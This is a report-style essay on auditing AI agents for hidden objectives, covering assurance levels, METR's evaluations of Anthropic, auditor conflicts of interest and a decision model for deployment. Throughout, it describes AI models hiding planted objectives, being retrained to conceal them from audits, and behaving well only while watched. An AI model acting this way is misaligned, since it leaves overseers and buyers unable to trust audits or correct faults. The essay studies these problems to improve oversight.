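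The level of an audit strongly affects whether it can find a hidden objective. In Anthropic's auditing game, the three teams that found the planted objective had a sample of the training data, and the team without it failed. An auditor gets no training data at level 1, subsets of it at level 2 and all of it only at level 3. A level 1 auditor also can't run a probe or a sparse autoencoder, because those need the model's activations, so it has only conversation and the model's written reasoning to work with. The firm in the bank's story examined internals and training records, so it was working at level 2 or above. According to Brundage and colleagues, audits in practice reach level 1 at most.

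A higher level doesn't compensate for a weak tool, because the levels mostly describe how well the auditor can rule out mistakes and deceit by the company. Even at level 3, Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques as a remaining uncertainty. A completely honest developer could give an auditor access to every file, and the auditor could still miss about four in ten hidden objectives, as happened with the best tool in AuditBench.

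How rigorous an audit needs to be also depends on what people will use it for. Brundage and colleagues separate audits that reduce uncertainty for a private decision from audits that make a commitment believable where trust or enforcement is weak. The bank's purchase is a private decision. The managers can start with small payments, watch the agent and switch it off if necessary, so a level 1 or level 2 audit might be enough. But if two rival developers, or the United States and China, agree not to train a certain kind of model, each side has a strong motive to cheat and a lot to lose if the other cheats first. Neither can rely on an auditor who takes documents at face value. Brundage and colleagues think that agreements between states may need level 4. They warn that a single standard for both purposes would be too weak for the treaty or too burdensome for the bank.

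### What evaluators can see and publish

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators did not meet even level 1 and had the same access to a model as any paying customer. Developers' safety documents sometimes left out the evaluators' names, and the contracts for the work were usually confidential.

The best-documented exception is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. METR did not regard its early work on GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 as auditing, because non-disclosure agreements gave it no right to tell outsiders what it had found. By October 2025 it had better terms, and METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models might commit sabotage, using unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, count this among the first level 1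 audits, which seems fair on the evidence they give. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted copy.

Two months later METR published a much more critical review. Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support this, and noted that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Somebody at the bank who read only the last line would learn that an outside reviewer agreed with Anthropic, but not that the reviewer had found Anthropic's own argument inadequate.

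METR also kept its original review online, so the record of the failure survives, and recommended it to readers over the updated version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

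METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR had to submit some earlier reports for approval, but no company had the right to approve this one. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

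METR discloses what it conceded in return. Any company could leave the exercise silently before it approved the use of its information, so a company that disliked how the exercise was going could have withdrawn without readers knowing it had taken part. Companies could remove non-public details, and METR mentioned a removal only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and did not consider particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a buyer choosing between two agents would want one.

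METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. A reader commented on the cross-company report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. An auditor that takes no fees can therefore still be afraid of losing its access.

Anthropic has since given up some of that power. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 the company gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the access that its own risk assessment teams have. METR may publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may remove only limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may comment publicly on whether a removal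 was justified. But METR is so far the only evaluator on these terms. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, still need the company's permission to publish. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, and six companies have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations.

Redactions can make an audit harder for outsiders to check, as happened with a separate METR report on Anthropic published that November. METR staff had spent eleven weeks working with sensitive internal data and interviews. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, and that "we redacted a lot". He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were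 commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. In its summary, published in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

Access this deep goes well beyond level 1. But readers of a heavily redacted report, much like the bank's managers, have only a conclusion and the auditor's reputation to go on. Developers have reasons to be careful about what they share. METR had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

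### When trusted auditors were wrong

The best evidence that auditors' incentives can ruin an audit comes from a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat and described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Certain factories there had to send the state regulator regular pollution audits. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news risked losing a client.

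The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, picked at random, the researchers changed the arrangement by assigning the auditor at random, paying a fixed fee from a central pool, and sending a second team to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their emissions, presumably because a clean report had become harder to get. The researchers changed several things together, so the experiment doesn't cleanly show how much each change mattered, but it does show that the same kind of auditor, using the same instruments,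 could have reported honestly all along.

Certification can also mislead because of who applies for it. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) compared websites that display a certifier's seal to reassure visitors with websites that don't, using data on which sites sent spam or spread unwanted software. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe checked little before it issued a seal, and a dubious site has more to gain from a seal than a site that people already trust. BBBOnline, a rival programme with somewhat stricter requirements, did not show this pattern, and its seal seemed to have some limited value.

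Edelman's comparison shows that visitors who preferred sites with the TRUSTe seal would have been choosing from the worse group, though it doesn't show that the seal made any site worse. The same could happen with a cheap certificate for AI agents, which would appeal most to the developers whose word buyers trust least. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to solve adverse selection, but on this evidence audits will do so only if careless developers fail them.

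Credit ratings before 2008 show what can happen when a whole market relies on such verdicts. Banks that bundled home loans into securities chose and paid the agency that rated them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by the US Congress, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Investors had believed the ratings, and rules required many of them to hold highly rated securities, so they had little reason to look further.

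The commission blamed both pressure from the firms that paid for ratings and flawed computer models, which were built on data that included no nationwide fall in house prices. Honest agencies would still have got many of the ratings wrong, and honest auditors can get hidden-objective audits wrong too. A better way of paying auditors would remove the motive to overlook problems, but it would not fix a probe that scores lies as more honest than the truth.

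Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop their frauds, as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large customers. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI models, so an auditor that relies on their fees can hardly avoid the same problem. A similar worry applies to certificates such as AIUC-1, because the body behind the standard also has an interest in insurance.

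Outsiders can also be wrong to distrust an audit. After the 2008 Chinese milk scandal, consumers lost confidence in companies across the industry, and such distrust can last for years. If one audited agent fails badly enough, the next bank may reject a sound audit.

### False assurance from an honest audit

In Gujarat somebody reported a false number, but an audit can also mislead people when everybody involved is honest and every sentence in it is true.

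Suppose 1,000 agents are on the market and 20 of them have a hidden objective. Twelve of the 20 reveal it under careful questioning, and eight never do. The auditor reports the twelve to their developers, who retrain them until they pass. If the retraining removes the objective, eight faulty agents remain instead of 20, and buyers are right to feel safer. If it only teaches the twelve to hide the objective, 20 faulty agents remain, and all 1,000 now have a clean report. Buyers have also lost a chance to catch one of the twelve in their own trials, as a bank might have done before the retraining.

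Anthropic's researchers produced the second outcome on purpose when they trained Claude 3.5 Haiku never to reveal the objective they had planted. A developer who trains a model until a particular test stops flagging it could produce the same outcome by accident, and from outside it would look the same as the first outcome.

Auditing practice makes this harder to notice. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to work closely with companies and let them fix faults before publication. This improves safety when the fixes work, but it also means the public mostly sees favourable reports. A buyer who has never seen an auditor fail anything can't tell a strict auditor from a lenient one.

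Readers can also draw a wrong conclusion from an accurate audit by applying it to something the auditor didn't examine. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. The auditor may have examined the developer's safest product, while the developer uses a riskier version internally. The developer may have changed the agent's instructions or tools since the audit. Or each part may be safe alone but dangerous in combination. For example, the bank's agent might have passed an audit as a program that writes reports, and then been given the power to release money.

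Financial auditors call part of this problem the "expectations gap". The public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while the auditors have promised much less. The gap has persisted through decades of regulation and standard wording, so a clearly labelled assurance level will probably not close it for AI. A bank manager deciding whether to approve a purchase may learn much less from the words "limited assurance" on the cover than another auditor would.

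False assurance can leave a buyer worse off than no audit. A bank that believes a weak audit may let an AI agent make payments on its own, when it would otherwise have refused the agent or at least required a human signature on every payment. A weak audit that nobody believes wastes money, but it doesn't lead anyone to drop those precautions.

### Changing what auditors gain and lose

The obvious remedy is to stop companies from choosing and paying their auditors, which worked for plants in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and, at level 3, payment by someone other than the audited company. METR already charges no fees, and in August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months.

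Random assignment is harder to copy. In Gujarat the state already required the audits, so plants could not refuse the auditor they were given. AI developers mostly choose whether to take part, and in METR's cross-company exercise they could leave halfway through. Random assignment also needs a pool of auditors who can do the same job, and there is only one evaluator at Anthropic's highest tier.

Publishing failures would help buyers judge the auditors as well as the models. METR, for example, kept its critical original review available. When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do, and to report the gap. Some secrecy will remain because a published description of a security hole can help an attacker, but an auditor can nearly always say that a company failed without explaining how to exploit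 the failure.

Expiry dates address audits that were right when finished but have since gone out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they change. Slow-moving matters such as company governance might need a review once or twice a year, a new release would trigger another review, and software would monitor the fastest-changing parts continuously. In the bank's case, the clean report would have lapsed on the day the developer replaced the underlying model. This reform is cheap compared with the others, and it requires trusting only the developer to disclose the change.

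Somebody also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. Their model is the body that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal, though they concede that conflicts of interest are still a problem in financial auditing despite the post-Enron reforms.

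The more basic difficulty is that an overseer can't check an audit without knowing the right answer. In Gujarat a second team could measure the chimney again, but a second team of AI auditors with the same probes would miss the same hidden objective. A partial solution would be to secretly include models with planted objectives among the real ones and see how many the auditors catch. This would at least expose lazy and incompetent auditors. It would be weaker evidence of how well auditors find objectives that arise naturally, for the same reasons that AuditBench is hard to generalise from.

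*Both Eyes Open* (Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, 2023) warns against relying on payments to auditors for the faults they find. It models a market in which AI companies buy oversight from private regulators, the government rewards those regulators, and everyone gradually copies whichever strategy is most successful. If regulators earn money only by catching unsafe behaviour, companies learn to behave well when the regulators are watchful. The regulators then catch nothing and earn nothing, so they have little reason to invest in better methods. The paper recommends that governments reward regulators by default, and withhold the reward if a regulator turns out to have missed something it should have caught.

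This suits hidden-objective audits better than a bounty, because an auditor who honestly finds nothing still gets paid. It also discourages false accusations, which a bounty would encourage. But the penalty works only if somebody discovers the miss, and a hidden objective may go unnoticed until the agent has done damage. The auditor who cleared the bank's agent could collect rewards for years before anyone learned that the report was wrong.

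## How an audit result changes a decision to deploy

Believing an audit affects deployment only when it moves a gatekeeper from waiting to going ahead, or the other way. A bank can believe an audit and still do what it would have done without one. Brundage and colleagues expect better-founded confidence to bring in more adopters, but how many depends on the risk each buyer was already willing to run. The small decision model below is this report's own illustration. Its numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic and don't describe any real audit or buyer.

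### The rule for deploying

Suppose a buyer is considering an AI agent that may have a hidden fault, such as a hidden objective. Deploying a sound agent brings a gain B, deploying a faulty one brings a loss L, and waiting brings neither. If p is the probability of a fault, deploying beats waiting when (1 − p)B is larger than pL, which is the same as

p < t, where t = B/(B + L).

The threshold t is the buyer's risk tolerance. It is 2% if the buyer would lose 49 times as much from a faulty agent as it would gain from a sound one, and 10% if the buyer would lose nine times as much.

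A buyer with an older system can count B and L as the extra gain and extra loss from replacing it. The rule then covers the choice between a modest agent and a more capable one. If the possible damage grows faster than the benefit as agents become more capable, the buyer's tolerance falls and it needs better evidence before each upgrade.

Doctors have had a version of this rule since 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain in *The threshold model revisited* that a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. The deployment rule is the same, with "deploy" in place of "treat" and "the agent is sound" in place of "the patient is sick". They also report that the rule's thresholds often seem implausibly far from those doctors use in practice,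 and one possible reason is that people don't weigh harms and benefits equally. A bank manager who fears blame for an accident more than blame for a missed opportunity might give losses three times the weight. A manager who would otherwise accept a 10% chance that the agent is unsound would then accept only 3.6%.

### One audit, two buyers

Say that 5% of agents like this one have a hidden fault, and that an auditor catches 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 agents, 500 are faulty and 100 of those pass the audit. Of the 9,500 sound agents, 9,025 pass. So 100 of the 9,125 agents with a clean report are faulty, which is 1.1%. With s for the sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate, a pass changes p to

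p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The table compares a cautious buyer, whose tolerance is 2%, with a bolder one, whose tolerance is 10%. A failed audit raises p to 46%, so neither would deploy.

| | Cautious buyer | Bolder buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of deploying without an audit | 0% | 100% |
| Chance of deploying with an audit | 91.25% | 91.25% |
| Chance of deploying a faulty agent without an audit | 0% | 5% |
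| Chance of deploying a faulty agent with an audit | 1% | 1% |

Without the audit, the cautious buyer would have waited, because a 5% chance of a faulty agent is above its tolerance. With the audit, it deploys in 91% of cases, but in 1% of all cases it deploys a faulty agent, a risk it didn't take before. The bolder buyer would have deployed anyway. The audit stops 8.75% of its deployments, slightly more than half of which are of sound agents, and cuts its chance of deploying a faulty one from 5% to 1%. Because the audit speeds up deployment only for the cautious buyer and reduces it for the bolder one, a salesman will want audits if all his customers are cautious and complain about them if all are bold.

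A weaker audit may not change the cautious buyer's decision. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had people look for deliberate sabotage in records of research. At one cut-off, the auditors flagged 51% of the sabotaged records and 31% of the honest ones. With those error rates, a pass would lower p only to 3.6%. The imaginary bank in the earlier sections lowered its estimate of the chance of a hidden fault from one in a hundred to one in two thousand after a clean report. If its auditor wrongly flagged 5% of sound agents, that change would be justified only if the auditor also caught about 95% of hidden faults.

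### When buyers trust the wrong number

The buyer decides whether to deploy based on how sensitive it believes the audit is, but the resulting harm depends on the audit's actual sensitivity. Suppose the auditor catches only 20% of faulty agents but everyone believes it catches 80%. After a pass, the cautious buyer thinks the probability that the agent is faulty is 1.1% and deploys it. The real probability is 4.2%, more than twice the buyer's tolerance. The buyer ends up with a faulty agent in 4% of all cases, rather than the 1% it would if the auditor did catch 80%.

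This buyer would have been better off without an audit, because it loses slightly more than B on average by following the auditor and would have lost nothing by waiting. With these numbers, an audit has to catch at least 63% of faulty agents before the cautious buyer gains anything by acting on a pass. The best tool in AuditBench found the hidden behaviour in 58% of runs. This suggests that 63% is a demanding requirement, although the AuditBench figure is not the sensitivity of any commercial audit.

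The bolder buyer gains a little even from the bad audit, because it would have deployed anyway and the auditor stops one faulty agent in five. A poor audit is therefore most dangerous to buyers who would not have deployed without it. Conversely, if the auditor catches 80% of faulty agents but the cautious buyer believes it catches only 20%, the buyer keeps waiting and misses a deployment that would have been worth the risk.

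Counting how many agents the auditor passes would do little to reveal the mistake. The good auditor passes 91% of agents and the bad one 94%. These rates are close because most agents are sound and both auditors pass nearly all of those. To tell the two auditors apart this way, the buyer would need several hundred audits and would have to know how common faults were.

According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), auditors can correct for the failures they miss if they know what fraction they detect. If they don't know, the failures they have found give only an upper limit on the share of the system's behaviour that is aligned with what people want. If auditing gets worse as systems grow, measured alignment could stay flat while true alignment falls towards zero.

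### Losses that fall on other people

So far L has covered only the buyer's losses. If the bank's agent wrongly freezes payments across the country, shops and employees lose money too, and the bank won't compensate most of them. Suppose everyone's losses total 199 times B. Society's tolerance is then 0.5%, a quarter of the cautious buyer's. Even the accurate audit leaves p at 1.1%, so the cautious buyer would deploy the agent although the risk is above society's tolerance. To bring p down to 0.5%, the auditor would have to catch 91% of faulty agents at the same false-positive rate.

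Society can still be better off with the audit, because the bolder buyers would have deployed without one. Suppose 1,000 buyers, half of them cautious and half bolder, are each considering a different agent. Without audits, the 500 bolder buyers deploy, and about 25 of their agents are faulty. With audits, about 912 buyers deploy, but only about 10 of their agents are faulty.

If 900 of the 1,000 buyers are cautious, audits double the number of faulty agents in use. Without audits, only 100 buyers would deploy, and about 5 of their agents would be faulty. With audits, about 912 would deploy and about 10 agents would be faulty, as before. On these assumptions, society gains from the audit as long as at least one buyer in eight would deploy without one. People who disagree about whether auditing makes the world safer may be assuming different mixes of buyers.

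*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which a new technology makes every sector grow faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors can't go back once they have adopted it. In this model, firms adopt the technology inefficiently fast when they bear only part of the damage. They may also be most cautious in the wrong sectors, because the sectors where adopters would suffer most aren't necessarily those where society would suffer most.

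In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, taxes that differ by sector can close the gap because they make each firm pay for the harm it would do to others. In the bank's case, such a tax would lower the cautious buyer's tolerance from 2% to 0.5%, and the buyer would then demand a better audit without being ordered to. Where such taxes are impractical, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

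### How many months an audit saves

The cautious buyer need not wait forever. It could hold back while others use the agent, and deploy once enough time has passed without an incident. Suppose a faulty agent has a 20% chance each month of doing something that exposes the fault, and a sound agent never does anything of the kind. After n quiet months, the probability of a fault is

p × 0.8ⁿ / (p × 0.8ⁿ + 1 − p).

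The figure falls from 5% to 2.1% after four months and 1.7% after five. The buyer would deploy after five months, so an audit it trusts today would save five months.

Suppose instead that the fault has only a 2% chance of showing up each month, as one might expect if an agent conceals what it is doing. Without an audit, the buyer has to wait 47 months before p falls below 2%. The audit saves that wait, minus the time the audit itself takes. A three-month audit therefore saves 44 months for the concealed fault, compared with two months for the conspicuous one.

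Acemoglu and Lensman describe the same kind of learning as "no news is good news". If disasters would arrive at a rate λ, the probability p that one is coming falls by λp(1 − p) per unit of time while nothing happens, so people learn slowly when λ is small. They assume for simplicity that society learns at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology. But the cautious buyer will have no record of quiet months to learn from if every buyer waits for the others to use the agent first.

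Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing from learning by waiting. Using a technology more widely produces information about it, but may lock it in even if it is dangerous. Waiting preserves the option to stop, but delays the benefits. Where a firm doesn't bear all the harm, they argue for a cap on how fast the technology may spread, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. A good audit provides evidence about the agent before anyone at the bank or elsewhere has to depend on it, which neither kind of learning does.

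Relying on an accurate audit can be safer than waiting for a record without incidents. A buyer who relies on the audit deploys a faulty agent in 1% of all cases, compared with 1.6% for a buyer who waits five months for the conspicuous fault and 1.9% for one who waits 47 months for the concealed fault. But if the auditor catches only 20% of faults, the audited buyer deploys a faulty agent in 4% of cases, and waiting would have been a much better policy.

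This matters most for deception. When a fault rarely shows in use, finding it without an audit is very slow, so a trusted audit brings deployment forward by years. But if the auditor was wrong, experience also takes years to correct the mistake. Within twelve months of deployment, 93% of the agents with the conspicuous fault would have shown it, but only 22% of those with the concealed one. If a fault never showed until some rare and important occasion, a record without incidents would not be evidence that the agent was sound, and the buyer would have only the audit to go on.

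Concealed faults are probably also harder for auditors to find, since an agent that behaves well in front of customers may do the same in front of auditors. A buyer who knew this would assume that the audit had low sensitivity to such faults and give a clean report little weight, so the audit would save no time. Auditors earn trust on conspicuous faults, where their errors soon come to light. Buyers go wrong when they extend that trust to concealed faults, where errors don't soon surface.

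### What the information is worth

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much better a person can expect to do with it than without it. The accurate audit is worth 0.41B to the cautious buyer, who would otherwise gain nothing, and 0.31B to the bolder one, whose expected gain rises from 0.50B to 0.81B. A cautious buyer with a million dollars to gain should therefore pay up to about $410,000 for the audit, which is within the rough price range that Brundage and colleagues give for their most limited kind of audit.

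An audit has no value if no possible result would change the decision. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* likewise tells doctors that a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence what they do. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how to find the range of probabilities in which an imperfect test is worth doing. For the cautious buyer and the accurate audit, that range is 0.13% to 8.8%. A buyer who starts below it would deploy even after a fail, and a buyer who starts above it would wait even after a pass. Within the range, the audit can only delay deployment for buyers who start below 2% and can only speed it up for those who start above 2%.

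Getting a test result for free can't make someone worse off on average if they know the test's error rates and can ignore the result. In a market, though, audits can hurt developers who don't buy them. Once most careful developers have bought an audit, buyers grow suspicious of agents without one. A small developer that has a sound agent but can't afford an audit may then lose sales it would have made before anyone offered audits. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) surveys the research on how sellers prove quality, including why good sellers don't all disclose it voluntarily and whether certifiers report accurately.

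*Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025) gives some reason to take such costs seriously. Its experiment measured the average profit in groups of two sellers and two buyers. Accurate certification raised profits before fees, but the fees cancelled the gain. Certification that made errors did not raise profits even before fees, and lowered them after fees. An experimental market differs greatly from a bank buying an AI agent, and the participants were not trying to avoid catastrophes. Still, the experiment shows that a certificate can carry some information and leave the people in a market worse off.

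An audit can also lose part of its benefit because buyers stop checking for themselves. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows in theory how advice from an AI can make final decisions worse, because people check less themselves before the advice is accurate enough to replace their own checks. An auditor's advice could have the same effect. If the bank's own trials would have caught half of the faults the auditor missed, dropping those trials doubles the bank's chance of deploying a faulty agent, from 0.5% to 1%.

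### What the model leaves out

The model treats deployment as a single decision with a fixed loss, L. In practice the bank can start small, which reduces both L and the need for an audit. Starting small works better when a fault takes five months on average to appear than when it takes 50. The bank can also accept a larger possible loss. After a pass, the cautious buyer could let its possible loss grow from 49 to 90 times B before deploying stopped being worthwhile, but at that point the added risk would cancel the whole benefit of the audit.

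The 1,000 buyers were each considering a different agent, so the faults were independent. If they all buy the same agent after the same audit, the average number of faulty deployments is still 10, but it comes from a 1% chance that all 1,000 are faulty. A thousand banks freezing payments on the same day would do far more damage than a thousand failures spread over years. Society's tolerance for the risk of a fault in a widely used agent should therefore be lower than 0.5%, though each bank's own tolerance might not change.

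If a second auditor had the same error rates and missed faults independently of the first, passing both audits would lower p to 0.23%, well within society's tolerance. But Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, point out that AI auditors built on the same underlying model tend to miss the same things. When the correlation between their misses is 0.5, any number of such auditors is worth at most two independent ones. In the example, that correlation raises the share of faulty agents that both auditors miss from 4% to 12%. Passing both audits then leaves p at about 0.7%, which society would refuse.

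Finally, the model assumes that s depends only on the auditor's methods, but it also depends on who hires the auditor. An auditor who detects 80% of faults but reports only a quarter of those detected, for fear of losing clients, has a sensitivity of 20%. Duflo and colleagues' figures from Gujarat imply that auditors hired by the plants they checked flagged at most 12% of the plants that exceeded the particulate limit.

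A developer can get a similar result from honest auditors if it is allowed to hire several and publish only the report it likes. With three independent attempts at the accurate audit, a faulty agent has a 49% chance of passing at least once, and almost every sound agent will also pass at least once. A buyer who sees only the pass but knows about the other attempts should put p at 2.5%, which is above the cautious buyer's tolerance. If the cautious buyer doesn't know about them, it will put p at 1.1% and deploy.

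## Whether buyers and insurers wait for audits

In the decision model, an accurate audit brought deployment forward only for a cautious buyer who was waiting because of the risk of a hidden fault. Real buyers also wait because they see no use for an agent or have nobody to run it, and an audit that finds no hidden objectives in a model doesn't solve either problem. The advocates' claim therefore holds only if many buyers are waiting because they lack assurance and will go ahead once they get it.

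### What buyers say is holding them back

Public bodies have asked firms why they don't use AI. The US Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026, and *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* (Smith) reports the answers for North Carolina, which closely tracks the country as a whole. *Adopting and investing in AI* (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, 2026) reports what euro-area firms told the European Central Bank in late 2025. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asked firms with at least ten employees that had considered AI but did not use it. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the Bulgarian chamber of commerce (BCCI), reports the 2025 figures from Eurostat's database.

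Consultancies and software companies have asked managers about AI agents in particular. The accounting and consulting firm EY surveyed 500 senior business leaders in April 2025 (Tech Brew, *Trust is the biggest obstacle to adopting AI agents, EY finds*, 2025). Harvard Business Review and Workato, which sells software for connecting a company's systems, surveyed more than 600 technology leaders. *Business leaders still don't trust AI agents, Harvard survey shows* (Kulp, 2025) describes that survey, and Fortune (2025) lists the obstacles it found. For *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), the consultancy McKinsey surveyed people responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026.

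| Survey | Who answered | Most common answers |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau (Smith) | North Carolina firms with no plans to use AI in the next six months | Does not apply to the business 63%; lack of knowledge 22%; privacy or security 22%; cost 7% |
| European Central Bank (Ferrando and colleagues) | Euro-area firms not using AI | Not useful 30%; does not fit existing systems, about 20%; lack of skills, about 20% |
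| Eurostat (BCCI) | EU firms that considered AI but do not use it | Lack of expertise 70%; unclear legal consequences 54%; data protection and privacy 53% |
| EY (Tech Brew) | Senior business leaders, on agents | Cybersecurity 35%; data privacy 30% |
| Harvard Business Review and Workato (Fortune) | Technology leaders, on agents | Cybersecurity and privacy 31%; quality of output 23%; unready business processes 22% |
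| McKinsey (McKinsey) | People who oversee AI, on scaling up agents | Security and risk, nearly two-thirds |

Firms without AI mostly say that they have no use for it or couldn't run it, while managers who are thinking about agents name security as their main concern. The answers differ partly because the surveys reached different people. A plumbing firm that has never considered AI has no reason to worry about its security, whereas many of McKinsey's respondents manage risk as part of their jobs. EY and McKinsey may also have contributed to the difference, since they sell advice on managing the risks that their respondents named.

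The firms in Eurostat's group most resemble the imaginary bank, because they considered using AI but did not go ahead. Their answers also support the advocates of auditing better than the other official figures do. More than half named unclear legal consequences, and an audit could help by recording evidence of care, as Brundage and colleagues expect. An audit could also replace some of the expertise that 70% lacked if they needed help judging a system, but not if they had nobody to operate one. An audit could do less for the North Carolina group. Settling every worry about privacy and security would remove an obstacle for only 22% of those firms, and some of that 22% may also think that AI has nothing to offer them.

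Deception is not among the leading answers in any of these surveys. McKinsey's main AI survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, August 2026), asked firms which AI risks they were working to reduce. The answers range from inaccuracy and cyberattacks to environmental impact and political stability, but do not include deception or hidden objectives. The nearest is "unauthorized or unintended action", which would cover a payments agent that secretly closed cases without examining them, but also one that misunderstood an instruction.

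So the surveys can't show whether buyers are unworried about deception or just weren't asked about it. A manager who fears that an agent will cut corners and hide it might well choose "security" or "reliability" from the list. Ferrando and colleagues find that younger firms name distrust of AI output more often than established ones, but a firm can distrust output because it expects mistakes rather than deception.

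The concerns that buyers do name mostly require other kinds of checks. In the McKinsey trust survey, 74% of respondents considered inaccuracy a highly relevant risk, and 72% said the same of cybersecurity. A lie detector doesn't catch an error that the model represents as true. The bank's agent could misread one payment in fifty and still pass a flawless audit for hidden objectives, which also wouldn't show whether an outsider could steal customer records.

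A buyer's reasons for choosing one product over another can be mistaken for reasons to buy at all. CrewAI, which sells a platform for building agents, asked companies what mattered most in choosing such a platform. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that 34% said security and governance, 30% said ease of integration and 24% said reliability and performance. But 81% said their use of agents was already fully scaled or expanding. If these companies are going to buy a platform anyway, a certificate may move a sale from one vendor to another without increasing adoption.

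### How far adoption has gone without deception audits

Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks American employers whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. According to the table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October. It was 25.0% on 1 November, but by then an executive order had led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Older figures are not comparable because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about the production of goods or services.

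These percentages count every firm equally, regardless of size. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper for the Census Bureau, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, and that those firms accounted for 32% of employment. Willison's average for firms with at least 250 employees was 40.7% over the six surveys up to early October. Only about one firm in ten answered during the period Bonney and colleagues studied, but that still gave them about 117,000 responses.

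Other counts are much higher. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. A gap that wide suggests that the two figures describe different sets of firms as well as different behaviour. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 people who had been through its training programme for small businesses. They are an unusually ambitious group, but about 74% of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees should use it, so few of them can have been waiting for an auditor's report.

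Adoption of agents is a better test of whether buyers wait for audits than adoption of AI in general, because an agent can act without a person approving each step. Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 and found that 40% of organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up agents in at least one function, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

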